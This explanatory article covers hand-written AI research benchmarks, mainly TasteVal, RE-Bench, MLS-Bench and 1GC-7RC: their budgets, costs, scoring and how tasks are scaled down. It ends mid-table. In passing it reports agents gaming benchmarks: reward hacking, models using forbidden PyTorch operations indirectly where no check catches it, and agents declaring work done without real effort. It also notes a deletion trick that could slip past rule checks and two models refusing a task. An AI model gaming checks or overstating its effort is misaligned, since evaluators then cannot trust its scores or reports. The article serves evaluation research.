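# Expert-written AI research tasks under time and hardware limits

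## What expert-written research tasks are

An expert-written AI research task is a small machine learning problem that a specialist has set up so that an AI system can work on it alone and a program can grade the result. The task might be to make a training script run faster, choose better data for a small language model, or repair a deliberately damaged model. The system isn't given a method, so it has to try things, measure the results and decide what to try next. It has hours or days to do this, usually on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. Specialists collect these tasks into suites, also called benchmarks, and test many AI systems on the same suite.

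Here, a *task* or *environment* is a research problem together with its instructions, its files, a computer to work on, a budget and a way to score the result. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists almost exactly these parts for its own suite and adds a reference solution, which is written by humans, marks a known high score and is never shown to the AI system. An *agent* is the system that attempts the task, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Software around the model shows it the state of the work, runs its commands and returns the output, so that it can write code, run experiments and read the results.

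### One attempt from start to finish

The eight tasks in TasteVal, a suite from October 2026, are secret. But *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes the full text of an unused task, which is a good example of an expert-written research task.

The agent must select and order training data for a small language model of about 33.5 million parameters. It chooses 500 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The pool is uncleaned, so cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages are mixed with news articles and encyclopedia entries. The agent can change settings such as the learning rate, but not the rest of the training script. The score is the trained model's loss on unseen text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. The choice is hard because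 all nine languages count equally in the average. Zulu supplies only 12 million tokens, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the pool, but makes up a ninth of the score.

The instructions also limit the agent's edits to deleting lines, words or characters from a document, tidying the spacing and changing the case of letters. The agent may use any public model to rank the documents but not to translate them or write new ones. A submission that breaks a rule does not count. Getting a high score in a way that the task does not permit, or that its author did not intend, is called *reward hacking*.

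Besides the pool, the files include two sets of cleaner text for measuring the loss, a validation set and a test set. The agent can read the validation set and sees its score on it after each submission. It cannot see the test set or its test score, because an agent that tunes its choices against a visible score for days can fit the quirks of those particular documents.

The machine has one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. The agent has two budgets. The *compute budget* is 40 H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one hour of use of one H100. Idle GPU time doesn't count, so the agent can think without using up this budget. The *wall-clock budget* is 120 hours of elapsed time, including thinking and waiting. The attempt ends when either budget runs out.

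In most suites one agent does all the work, but Jaffe and Sherburn split it between two models to measure the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments in words, and a fixed second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. In the first experiment of their example, the Researcher asks for an equal share of tokens for each language, about 55.5 million, with no filtering. It has the Coder repeat the Zulu and Basque pages until they fill their share (the Zulu pages are used more than four times). A monitoring model checks that the description leaves no research decisions to the Coder. The Coder then builds the data file, trains the model, scores it on both sets and writes a report, and another monitor makes sure that the report contains no test scores or research advice. The Researcher reads the validation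 loss for each language, which gives it a baseline for judging more sophisticated data selection, and designs the next experiment.

This process repeats until the budget runs out. Each trained model that the Coder scores is a submission. The Researcher can mark one submission as official. If it doesn't, the submission with the best validation score is used. The final result comes from the *scoring function*, a program that turns a submission into a number without human judgment. In this task, it computes the loss on the hidden test set.

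A raw loss says little on its own, and nobody can average it with the results of a task scored in, say, percentages. Hence the *normalised score*:

normalised score = (agent's score − starting score) / (expert's score − starting score)

The starting score is the score of a deliberately weak *starting solution*, which Jaffe and Sherburn call the naive baseline. The expert's score, or *expert baseline*, is the result human specialists achieve when they attempt the task under stated conditions, though some suites use the score of a reference solution instead. In a hypothetical task where the starting solution has a loss of 5.0, the expert reaches 4.2 and the agent reaches 4.4, the agent's improvement of 0.6 is divided by the expert's 0.8 to give a normalised score of 0.75. An agent that beats the expert scores above 1.

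The printed example stops after one experiment, but *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of an attempt with several training runs. There, a single agent does all the work and gets no starter code. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100 to train a raw 4-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 3, to write short Python functions. It first tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for a dataset, wrote a training script with a filter to keep out the test problems, and started a run over 203,178 examples. That run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and found a missing configuration file, and the trained model solved 28.7 per cent of the problems. A last run on 30,000 examples raised this to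 37.3 per cent. The agent had spent more than half of its working time on a run that produced nothing. This was a failure of planning more than of knowledge, and it would not have shown up in a test without a time limit.

### Why specialists write them

Demand for these tasks comes largely from safety policy. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. The concern is that systems able to improve AI software could set off self-reinforcing progress, even without new hardware. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, many developers have also committed to choosing safeguards based on measurements of particular capabilities, so their choices depend on how accurate those measurements are.

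Writing a task by hand helps because the problem can be new. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and if that text included a task's solution or a close relative of it, the agent may be remembering the answer rather than working it out. This is called *contamination*. Jaffe and Sherburn admit a task to their suite only if no solution exists online and nobody could score well by carrying over the solution to a similar problem. An author who writes a task from scratch can also leave it open-ended, with no single right answer and a score that keeps rising as solutions improve. And since the author controls the instructions, the machine and the budget, a human specialist can attempt the same problem under nearly the same conditions, which provides a baseline for the agent's score.

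Expert-written tasks are laborious to make. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and implementing each task took 30 hours on average, and every task then had to pass three rounds of review. In the last round, a person tried first to cheat on the task and then to solve it. Suites made this way tend to be small, which makes their average scores less reliable. On TasteVal, an agent's results relative to the experts often differ by orders of magnitude from one task to the next, so the choice of tasks contributes more to the uncertainty than random variation between runs does. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

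### RE-Bench

The best-known suite is RE-Bench, published in 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. It has seven environments, each of which should take a human expert about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues, also at METR, describe each environment.

Two of the tasks reward speed. In one, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new examples) without changing the script's behaviour. In the other, it writes a kernel, a low-level program for the GPU, that computes running totals of a function over 10<sup>11</sup> random inputs. The score for each task is the logarithm of the time taken.

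Three of the tasks depend on a model's loss. In the first, the agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and must recover as much of the original performance as it can. In the second, it must build a model that predicts text in PyTorch, a standard programming library, using a limited set of operations that excludes division and exponentiation. The third is a scaling-law problem that resembles a decision large laboratories face before an expensive training run. The agent must predict the best trade-off between a model's width and its number of training steps for a run of 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, but its own experiments must stay below 10<sup>16</sup>, a fiftieth of that size. Its score combines the loss its chosen settings achieve with the error in its forecast of that loss.

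The last two tasks are scored by counting successes. In one, the agent fine-tunes the small version of GPT-2, an old and weak language model, into a chatbot, and another model, Llama-3 8B, judges how often the chatbot's answers beat those of two rival versions of GPT-2. In the other, the agent writes prompts and supporting code around GPT-3.5 to solve as many as possible of 175 unseen competition programming problems in Rust.

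In every task, METR has already chosen the question and the measure of success, and the agent has to find a way to improve the score. METR calls this research engineering, which seems fair because the agent doesn't decide what is worth studying. The scoring is imperfect. Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes use the forbidden PyTorch operations indirectly, in a way no automatic check catches, although they judge that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

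The suite has an unusually large number of human attempts for its size. According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, about ten per environment. METR told them to get the best score they could in that time. They could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than experts would have reached without help. How agents compared with the experts depends on how much time each gets.

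RE-Bench then acquired a second use. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated it from 170 tasks: 97 software tasks from a suite called HCAST, 66 very short ones called SWAA that take people seconds, and the seven from RE-Bench. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes the estimates, lists the same three sources. For each agent METR fits the curve

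p = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a task takes people, *h* the agent's horizon, β the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Fitting a curve like this requires successes and failures, but RE-Bench produces continuous scores. METR therefore rated all seven environments at eight hours and counted an attempt as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This conversion loses information, because an agent that just passes the human average counts the same as one that far exceeds it. Since all its tasks are rated at the same length, RE-Bench helps to estimate the long end of the curve but provides no information about its slope by itself.

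### The suites side by side

Later suites vary widely in size, in where their problems come from and in their time limits. The largest, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has 140 tasks based on recognised research questions from 12 areas of machine learning. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) allows as little as 40 minutes for training a model on a well-known public dataset. WeirdML, which its developer describes in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, has the tightest limit. In one of its tasks, the agent gets 1,000 clouds of points, each with a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star hidden among the noise, and has to write a single script that learns to tell the shapes apart in two minutes.

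| Suite | Authors and date | Tasks | Hardware | Limit per attempt | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Wijk and colleagues (METR), 2024 | 7 | GPU (at least for the kernel task) | 8 hours | Written for the suite |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026 | 8 | One H100 | 40 H100-hours or 120 hours elapsed | Written from scratch by the authors |
| AutoLab | Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | 36 | CPU only, or one GPU (H100 or L40S) | 2 to 12 hours | Written by researchers and engineers from problems they had met at work |
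| WeirdML | Its developer, in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, with results to February 2026 | 17 | One TITAN V (12 GB) | 2 minutes per submission, 5 submissions | Written for the suite |
| MLS-Bench | Lyu and colleagues, May 2026 | 140 | CPU or GPU; 704.7 H100-hours for the whole suite | Caps on actions and test runs | **Adapted** from known research questions, existing code and published methods |
| 1GC-7RC | Kampa and colleagues, May 2026 | 7 | One A100 (80 GB) | 40 to 120 minutes | **Adapted** from established public datasets |
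| PostTrainBench | Rank and colleagues, March 2026 | 28 (4 models × 7 benchmarks) | One H100 | 10 hours | **Adapted** from existing models and benchmarks |

To write a research task, an expert picks a skill worth measuring and builds the problem, the data and the scale around it. Other suites take their tasks from published papers, competitions or code repositories. Zhang and colleagues describe MLE-bench, for example, as 75 contests from the data-science site Kaggle repackaged for offline use. The problems in such suites, and often their solutions, were public before anyone thought to test agents with them. Expert-written tasks have fewer answers available online, but their results also depend on the choices the expert made.

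The adapted suites fall somewhere in between, and their makers deal with contamination in different ways. Lyu and colleagues switch off web search in their main experiments and include the strongest published method they could reproduce as a baseline, so an agent that merely recalls that method will probably at best match it. Kampa and colleagues also block the internet, and they forbid pretrained models for all but one task. They also say they want to test the machine-learning knowledge a model already has, and for that purpose recalling a known method is hardly a flaw. Rank and colleagues allow web access, forbid training on the test questions, and have a language model look for violations. A good score on any of these three is weaker evidence of invention than the same score on a problem nobody had posed before, though it may be good evidence of competence.

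The table lists the limits that the test's makers used, but other people can change them. *DAGLoop* (2026), which presents a new design for research agents, includes results on all 36 AutoLab tasks without time limits and on a different Nvidia GPU, the H800. The tasks and scoring programs are the original ones, but the scores are not comparable with those that Xu and colleagues obtained under time limits, because an agent that can run until it decides to stop doesn't have to weigh a long experiment against the hours it has left.

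## Why the limits are set where they are

### The bill for a suite

Whoever runs a suite pays for its limits many times over, because each model attempts each task several times:

total GPU-hours = tasks × models × repeated runs × GPU-hours per run

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on TasteVal's 8 tasks, with six runs per model on each task, for a total of 960 runs. At 40 H100-hours each, the runs need at most 38,400 H100-hours, or about $96,000 at their rate of $2.50 an hour. The true number is slightly lower because two models refused one of the tasks. Language model fees are extra, and averaged $190 a run when Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was the Researcher, almost twice the price of the GPU time.

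The human experts cost more than the GPUs. A run by one of the 24 experts cost $9,123 on average, so one run by each comes to about $219,000 in total. Most of this is pay, since the median expert worked 67 hours and the authors value each hour at $119.

These prices help explain why the suite has many models and few tasks. Another model as expensive as Opus 5.5, which cost $282 a run including GPU time, would add 48 runs and about $13,500. Another task would add 120 model runs, with up to $12,000 of GPU time, and three more experts at about $27,000, not including payment to the task's author. More tasks would reduce the uncertainty in the results the most, but they are also the most expensive addition.

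Now suppose that every run needed 1,000 GPUs for the same 40 hours. One run would cost $100,000 in GPU time, and all 960 would cost $96 million. A small group with a grant could not afford this, but a frontier company could. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day.

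The limit can't be too tight, or there would be no improvements to find. Jaffe and Sherburn accept a task only if a human expert can far exceed the starting solution on one H100 within 40 H100-hours, so they chose the problems and the budget to fit each other.

### The distance from frontier training

Assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in real training. This is about 40 per cent of the chip's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and an inefficient program would get much less. Forty hours then allow

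40 × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is some nine million times more, and would take a single H100 about 40,000 years. Grok 4's training run used nearly nine thousand times as much compute as even the hypothetical $96 million suite would give each run.

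Newer models have not necessarily used more training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some considerably less. That threshold is about 1.7 million times the compute of a TasteVal run. In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure covers both the initial training on text and the later stages, and Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more. Outside estimates for individual models are rough, and Epoch AI marks its figure of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. It is therefore reasonable to say that the largest known training run used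 nine million times as much compute as a TasteVal run, while a typical recent Claude model probably used less than two million times as much.

An agent's work on a TasteVal task has more in common with the experiments that precede a large training run than with the run itself. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies also spend a lot of compute on these experiments, to find which training recipes work best. Jaffe and Sherburn still put a single H100 far below the scale of frontier development.

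### What the budget counts

An agent only has to be careful with what its budget counts. The simplest budget is elapsed time, but if that is the only limit, a slow reply from the company that hosts the model can lower the agent's score. People also read and write more slowly than language models, so they would use more of their time before starting the first experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn instead count GPU-busy time, meaning time when nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program, shows some activity on the GPU. They want to know how much progress a researcher makes with a given amount of experimental compute, so they leave out the time the Researcher spends thinking and the Coder spends typing. The measure is crude in that a barely active GPU uses up the budget as fast as one at full load, while work that runs only on the CPU, such as filtering text by simple rules, doesn't count.

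TasteVal's second limit, 120 hours of elapsed time, is mostly a backstop. The median model run took 48 hours. Only 1.3 per cent of model runs reached 120 hours, and no human run did.

The GPU budget does not count tokens, so an agent can think more to save GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with a version of Opus 5.0 that could not sit idle during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens. It used its compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version and cost 53 per cent more. The 95 per cent interval on that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A token limit would have discouraged the extra thinking.

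Some suites cap the number of experiments or submissions; WeirdML, for example, allows five submissions. Under a cap on experiments, an agent does best by packing as much as it can into each one. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment on TasteVal, but this saved nothing there because the runs took the same GPU time as they would have separately.

A spending limit is the broadest kind of limit. METR used one to test agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Each attempt could cost up to $10,000 in GPU time and model fees over five days. The agents' software also pushed them to continue until they reached a large token limit, because agents often say they have finished without trying very hard.

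METR argues that a test should specify the whole budget if an agent is still improving when its cost is similar to a person's pay, because the test result then depends on when the money runs out. Measuring the budget in dollars also lets researchers estimate an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human and an agent would make equal progress on a problem.

A dollar limit is a problem because costs can change for reasons unrelated to research ability. In a preliminary test, Jaffe and Sherburn changed their software slightly so that it could reuse earlier prompts more cheaply. The Researcher's fees fell about fivefold, while its measured performance stayed the same. Under a dollar limit, the same model could then have run for longer and might have looked like a better researcher.

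### Forty hours on one GPU or one hour on forty

Forty hours on one H100 cost $100, and so does one hour on 40 H100s. But the two budgets test different things. If each experiment takes *c* hours on one GPU, a budget of *C* GPU-hours spread over *G* GPUs allows

rounds = *C* / (*G* × *c*)

with *G* experiments in each round. Take one-hour experiments and a budget of 40 GPU-hours. With one GPU, the agent gets 40 rounds and can plan each experiment in light of all the earlier results. With eight GPUs it gets five rounds of eight experiments. With 40 GPUs there is only one round, so the agent has to choose all 40 experiments before it has seen a single result.

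TasteVal's budget is serial, meaning that it allows one GPU and one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn call one researcher twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware. With half the hardware, it might not reach that score in the same time as the other researcher.

Frontier companies run many experiments in parallel. The METR test came closer to this by giving each agent four machines with 32 H100s in total, after earlier attempts with a single machine. The agents spent less time waiting and spent their model budget about twice as fast. They also seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments, although METR calls these observations anecdotal. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts, and METR suspects that the agents ran many of them inefficiently because the GPUs were always available.

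Two leading human contributors to the speedrun told METR that participants mostly work on a single H100 or a hosted notebook and move to a full machine only for final experiments. Each of the two had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. Extra GPUs help most when a researcher has more good ideas than one GPU can test.

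### Research in an hour: 1GC-7RC

The 1GC-7RC suite gives agents 40 to 120 minutes per attempt on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents five times on each of its seven tasks, and had no human experts to pay. One pass through all seven tasks takes at most seven hours, so the 245 runs needed no more than about 245 GPU-hours, roughly as many as six runs on TasteVal.

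In each task, the agent gets a locked program that loads the data and computes the score, and a working training script with plenty of room for improvement. The agent writes its own versions of the script, runs them and saves the trained models. When the time is up, the test software picks the best saved model and scores it outside the agent's workspace. On four of the tasks, the score comes from the validation set, which the agent can also test on, so some of those results may be slightly too high.

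| Task | Minutes | Score | Starting script | Best average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next character of Shakespeare | 40 | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 (Opus 4.7) |
| Sort small photographs into 200 classes | 120 | Accuracy | 34.3% | 69.0% (Opus 4.7) |
| Label every pixel of a photograph | 80 | Overlap with the true regions, from 0 to 1 | 0.660 | 0.832 (Sonnet 4.6) |
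| Predict which molecules inhibit HIV | 60 | Chance of ranking an inhibitor above a non-inhibitor | 0.706 | 0.778 (GPT-5.5) |
| Predict the type of forest from a table of measurements | 40 | Accuracy | 80.6% | 97.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Forecast the temperature of electricity transformers | 40 | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 (Opus 4.7) |
| Sort news articles into four topics | 40 | Accuracy | 79.3% | 93.2% (GPT-5.5) |

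The overall score is the average percentage improvement over the starting script. Opus 4.7 came first with 30.2 per cent, followed by Sonnet 4.6 (29.3), GPT-5.5 (28.7) and Opus 4.6 (28.1). Kimi K2.6 (23.3), Kimi K2.5 (19.0) and Qwen 3.6+ (18.8) were clearly behind. With five runs per task, the order of the top four means little. The average also depends heavily on the photograph task, where accuracy doubled. That task accounts for nearly half of Opus 4.7's score, while the forecasting task, where the starting script was already good, accounts for about one per cent.

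The limit is on elapsed time, so time that an agent spends reading and planning while the GPU is idle leaves less for training. In a 40-minute task, five minutes of planning before the first run took up an eighth of the time. The agent also has to judge which models can finish training in time. On the Shakespeare task, one of Qwen's attempts used a 24-layer network and only matched an eight-layer network from Kimi K2.6. Kampa and colleagues found that Qwen and the two Kimi models often chose a modern design that needed more training than the time limit allowed, when a well-tuned older design would have done better.

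Mistakes are also hard to repair in so little time. In one attempt at the pixel-labelling task, Qwen's script crashed because it applied a colour adjustment to the labels as well as the photographs. Qwen found the fault and wrote three new scripts, but none finished training before time ran out. This was one of six runs that produced no valid score. In three of the other five, the agent had saved its model in a form that the scoring program couldn't load.

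Running more experiments didn't help. Qwen launched the most training scripts, averaging about 13 per attempt, and had the lowest overall score. GPT-5.5 launched about seven and Opus 4.7 about eight. In one attempt at the molecule task, Qwen ran 36 scripts that all tuned the same basic network, which looks like a poor use of an hour. Seven agents are too few to separate the effect of the number of scripts from the ability of the models.

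GPT-5.5 used only half of its time on average but had the best average on three tasks. It often trained several small models, combined their predictions and stopped. Kampa and colleagues suspect that it was saving tokens. If an agent can stop early, a time limit doesn't show how well it would use all its time. Jaffe and Sherburn don't let their Researchers stop until the budget is used up.

With days instead of minutes, an agent can recover from a bad start, and learning from results matters more. On TasteVal, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score after the thirtieth GPU-hour, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution. The people with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure how much the score varies by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Few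 people would do this if they had only 40 minutes.

However, ranking the models may take less than 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results from the first part of each run. After ten hours, the order of the models by compute efficiency was almost the same as after 40, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). A ten-hour limit would have cut the GPU bill from $96,000 to $24,000. But the less of each run they included, the slower recent progress in compute efficiency appeared. The first ten hours of a 40-hour run also differ from a ten-hour run, because an agent that knows it has only ten hours will probably plan its experiments differently.

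## Shrinking a research problem until it fits

A company that trains a large multilingual model has to choose its training text, but that problem is far too big for one GPU and 40 hours. To shrink it, a task designer usually uses a smaller model and less data, fixes the training script, limits the agent to editing a narrow part of the code, replaces the real goal with a proxy measure, and prepares data and infrastructure in advance. Each of these cuts saves time or compute but also removes part of the original research. Jaffe and Sherburn made all six in the example task that they published but did not use in TasteVal, in which the agent selects web text in nine languages.

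### Cutting down a data problem

The task's model is a smaller version of Qwen3-0.6B, a public model with about 600 million parameters. Jaffe and Sherburn cut it from 28 layers to 8, made each layer narrower and reduced the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to about 50,000. The result has 33.5 million parameters. Going by the published dimensions, about 19 million of these are in the embedding table and only about 14 million are in the eight layers. A model this small probably learns little beyond spelling, grammar and common phrases. Text that would teach a large model to reason or write code may look worthless at this size, so the agent never has to decide how much of it to include.

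The training set is small too, at 500 million tokens or about 15 per parameter, but the agent selects it from a pool ten times larger. If every language gets an equal share, the agent can keep only the best 4 per cent of the 1.47 billion Mandarin tokens. It would have to keep more than half of the 95 million Turkish tokens, and Basque and Zulu wouldn't have enough text to fill their shares. The agent therefore has to filter some languages heavily and decide how often to repeat others, much as a company would. But a company that was short of Zulu text could also license books or pay people to write, and would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the money. The agent can't look for more text.

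The training script makes one pass through the chosen documents, with a fixed random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The agent can change ten settings, including the batch size, the learning rate and the schedule for changing it. It can't change the model's architecture or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it must submit one model for all nine languages rather than a separate model for each. With so much held constant, most of any improvement must come from the data. However, data and training methods affect each other. A research team without these limits could build a better tokenizer if it found that its current one broke Zulu words into too many fragments.

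Designers also limit which files or lines the agent may edit. In the data task, it controls the list of documents and the ten settings. MLS-Bench, the suite of 140 tasks by Lyu and colleagues, includes a task on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The agent may rewrite a GPU kernel and the short Python function that calls it, but not the timing code or the check on numerical error. This stops the agent from getting a faster time by tampering with the timing code. It also shows the agent where to look for improvements, whereas in a real training system, finding out whether attention, data loading or communication between GPUs is the slow part can be much of the work.

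The data task is scored by average loss on filtered web text, which is a proxy for what a company wants, a model that is useful to people who speak Zulu or Korean. A model can predict web pages well without being good at answering questions. For their own tasks on training language models, Lyu and colleagues use a broader proxy that adds accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Any such score also gives the agent a clear guide that real research often lacks. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set and the scoring method on four of TasteVal's tasks. The two Claude models they tested then used their compute about half as efficiently, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

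Finally, the agent receives its data and infrastructure ready for use. In the example, the text is already extracted from web pages, sorted by language and counted in tokens, and the usual software is installed. According to Zhang and colleagues, another suite, ResearchGym, supplies working code with the original paper's method removed, while AIRS-Bench supplies data and evaluation scripts but no starting code. An agent with working code can spend its budget on ideas, but one with only data must first build something that runs, and a low score may be due to a bug. Neither kind of task includes keeping thousands of GPUs running or tracing a fault in a data pipeline that several teams share.

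### What the agent may still decide

After all these cuts, the agent still has many choices. It can divide the 500 million tokens among the languages as it likes, repeat documents, split them, or leave a language out. It can delete menus and cookie notices from a page and keep the article. It also sets the order of the documents, since the script doesn't shuffle them. It could, for example, save the cleanest text for the end of training, when the learning rate is falling.

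The rules have to leave these choices open while ruling out shortcuts. Jaffe and Sherburn took the validation and test documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection of filtered web text. The most obvious shortcut is for the agent, which has internet access, to download the collection and train on similar text or on the test documents themselves. The rules therefore require every training document to come from the pool. Jaffe and Sherburn also made sure that no test or validation document has a near-duplicate in the pool, so the agent can't gain by searching for copies there.

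Another shortcut would be to have a strong language model translate German pages into Zulu. That would solve the shortage, but the score would then depend largely on the translator. The ban on translated and machine-written text prevents this, but it also excludes a serious research approach, because companies train models on synthetic text.

An agent allowed to delete single characters could in principle produce a sentence that was never on the page, because a long page contains the letters of many short sentences in the right order. A program that checks only whether the result could come from deletions would accept it. In TasteVal, the experiment monitor or the Coder enforces rules that the scoring script can't check, so one of them would have to notice the trick.

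### How many experiments fit

The number of experiments follows from the size of the model and the amount of data. Training a language model takes about

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when training corrects the error. The example task therefore needs

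6 × (3.35 × 10<sup>7</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>17</sup> operations per run.

If the GPU performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, one run takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. About 140 runs fit in 40 hours, and each costs about 70 cents in GPU time. The assumed speed is a quarter of the rate used above for an H100 in efficient training, because a model this small leaves much of the chip idle.

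An agent could reach this number if it used its whole budget on training, but choosing documents can also use the GPU. Reading text with a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Grading all 5 billion tokens in the pool with a public model of 100 million parameters would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations, as much as ten training runs. Grading them with the full Qwen3-0.6B would take about 17 hours at the same speed, more than 40 per cent of the budget. The agent has to decide whether a better filter is worth giving up dozens of experiments, or whether to try it on a sample first.

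The designer could have chosen a larger model and more data, but the number of runs falls quickly as both grow:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | Time at 10<sup>14</sup> a second | Runs in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 million | 500 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17 minutes | About 140 |
| 100 million | 1.5 billion | 9.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.5 hours | 16 |
| 335 million | 5 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 28 hours | 1 |

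The larger models would use the GPU more efficiently, so the last two rows overstate the run times. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the largest run would take seven hours, and five such runs would fit.

With 140 runs, an agent can get far by trial and error. It could raise and lower each language's share in 18 runs and try two alternatives for each of the ten settings in another 20. This would use about a quarter of the budget and require no theory of why one mixture of text is better than another. But the agent couldn't test every combination, since even two values for each of the ten settings would take 1,024 runs. With only one run, or five, the task mainly tests forethought, because the agent has to predict what will work from published results and its understanding of the problem.

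More trials also produce more lucky scores. If an agent makes 140 equally good submissions whose validation scores differ only by chance, the best will look, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with about 0.8 for the best of three. A hidden test set can later reveal that the best score was lucky, but by then the agent may have built many experiments on that submission.

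Shorter runs push a task further towards search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) examines autoresearch, a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent may change anything in the training script, but each run lasts exactly five minutes on one GPU, so 480 runs would fit in 40 hours. The agent may not use this freedom to try new ideas. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that if agents only adjust numerical settings within a fixed architecture, they offer little beyond ordinary tuning software.

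On TasteVal's secret test tasks, the strongest models and the human experts proposed far fewer than 140 experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per attempt, and the best human experts about 49, of which 11 were rejected by the monitor or cancelled. Runs on these tasks may be longer than in the example, and one experiment can contain several training runs. More experiments did not mean better results. Opus 4.7 proposed 46 per attempt, nearly twice as many as Opus 5.5, but used its compute less than a quarter as efficiently. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code instead of working through the Coder, it did about three times as many training runs but made about the same progress.

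### MLS-Bench: three tests and a method to invent

Lyu and colleagues built MLS-Bench to test whether agents can invent methods that work in more than one setting. Its 12 areas range from language models and robotics to causal reasoning and weather prediction. Each task poses one research question, such as how to design a better optimiser, the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. The agent gets existing code with a marked editable region, along with the code and results of at least three strong human-designed baselines. For the optimiser question, the baselines are the published optimisers Lion, Muon and a variant of AdamW. In the main experiments, the agent could take 20 actions on each task, including at most three test runs.

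The evaluator tests each method in several settings, at least three according to the design. In a clustering task, for example, the agent's algorithm has to group round clouds of points, interlocking crescents and images of handwritten digits. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, so an excellent result in one can't make up for failure in another. Where results vary a lot by chance, the evaluator repeats the training with several random seeds and averages the scores.

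Many of the other rules are meant to ensure that a better score comes from a better method. If the agent can change the model, the evaluator counts the trainable parameters and rejects any model above a set limit. Lyu and colleagues also lock settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, but let the agent change those that belong to the method, such as the learning-rate schedule in the optimiser task. In TasteVal's data example, by contrast, an agent gets full credit for an improvement from a better learning rate.

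Choosing the size of the editable region is harder. If it is too wide, the agent can find shortcuts, and if it is too narrow, a new method may be impossible to write. Lyu and colleagues make the region just wide enough to hold every established strong method for the problem, then check that each baseline, rewritten inside that region, matches its published performance. This is good evidence that the region has room for known methods, but the agent still can't implement a new method that requires changes elsewhere in the program.

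Task writers apply a similar check when they shrink an experiment. The smaller version must rank existing methods in the same order as the published results, although a new method could still behave differently at large scale.

### What the agents achieved

Lyu and colleagues tested five models on all 140 tasks. On each measurement, the weakest baseline scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The best human methods average less than 50 because the strongest baseline often differs between measurements.

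| | First test | Final submission |
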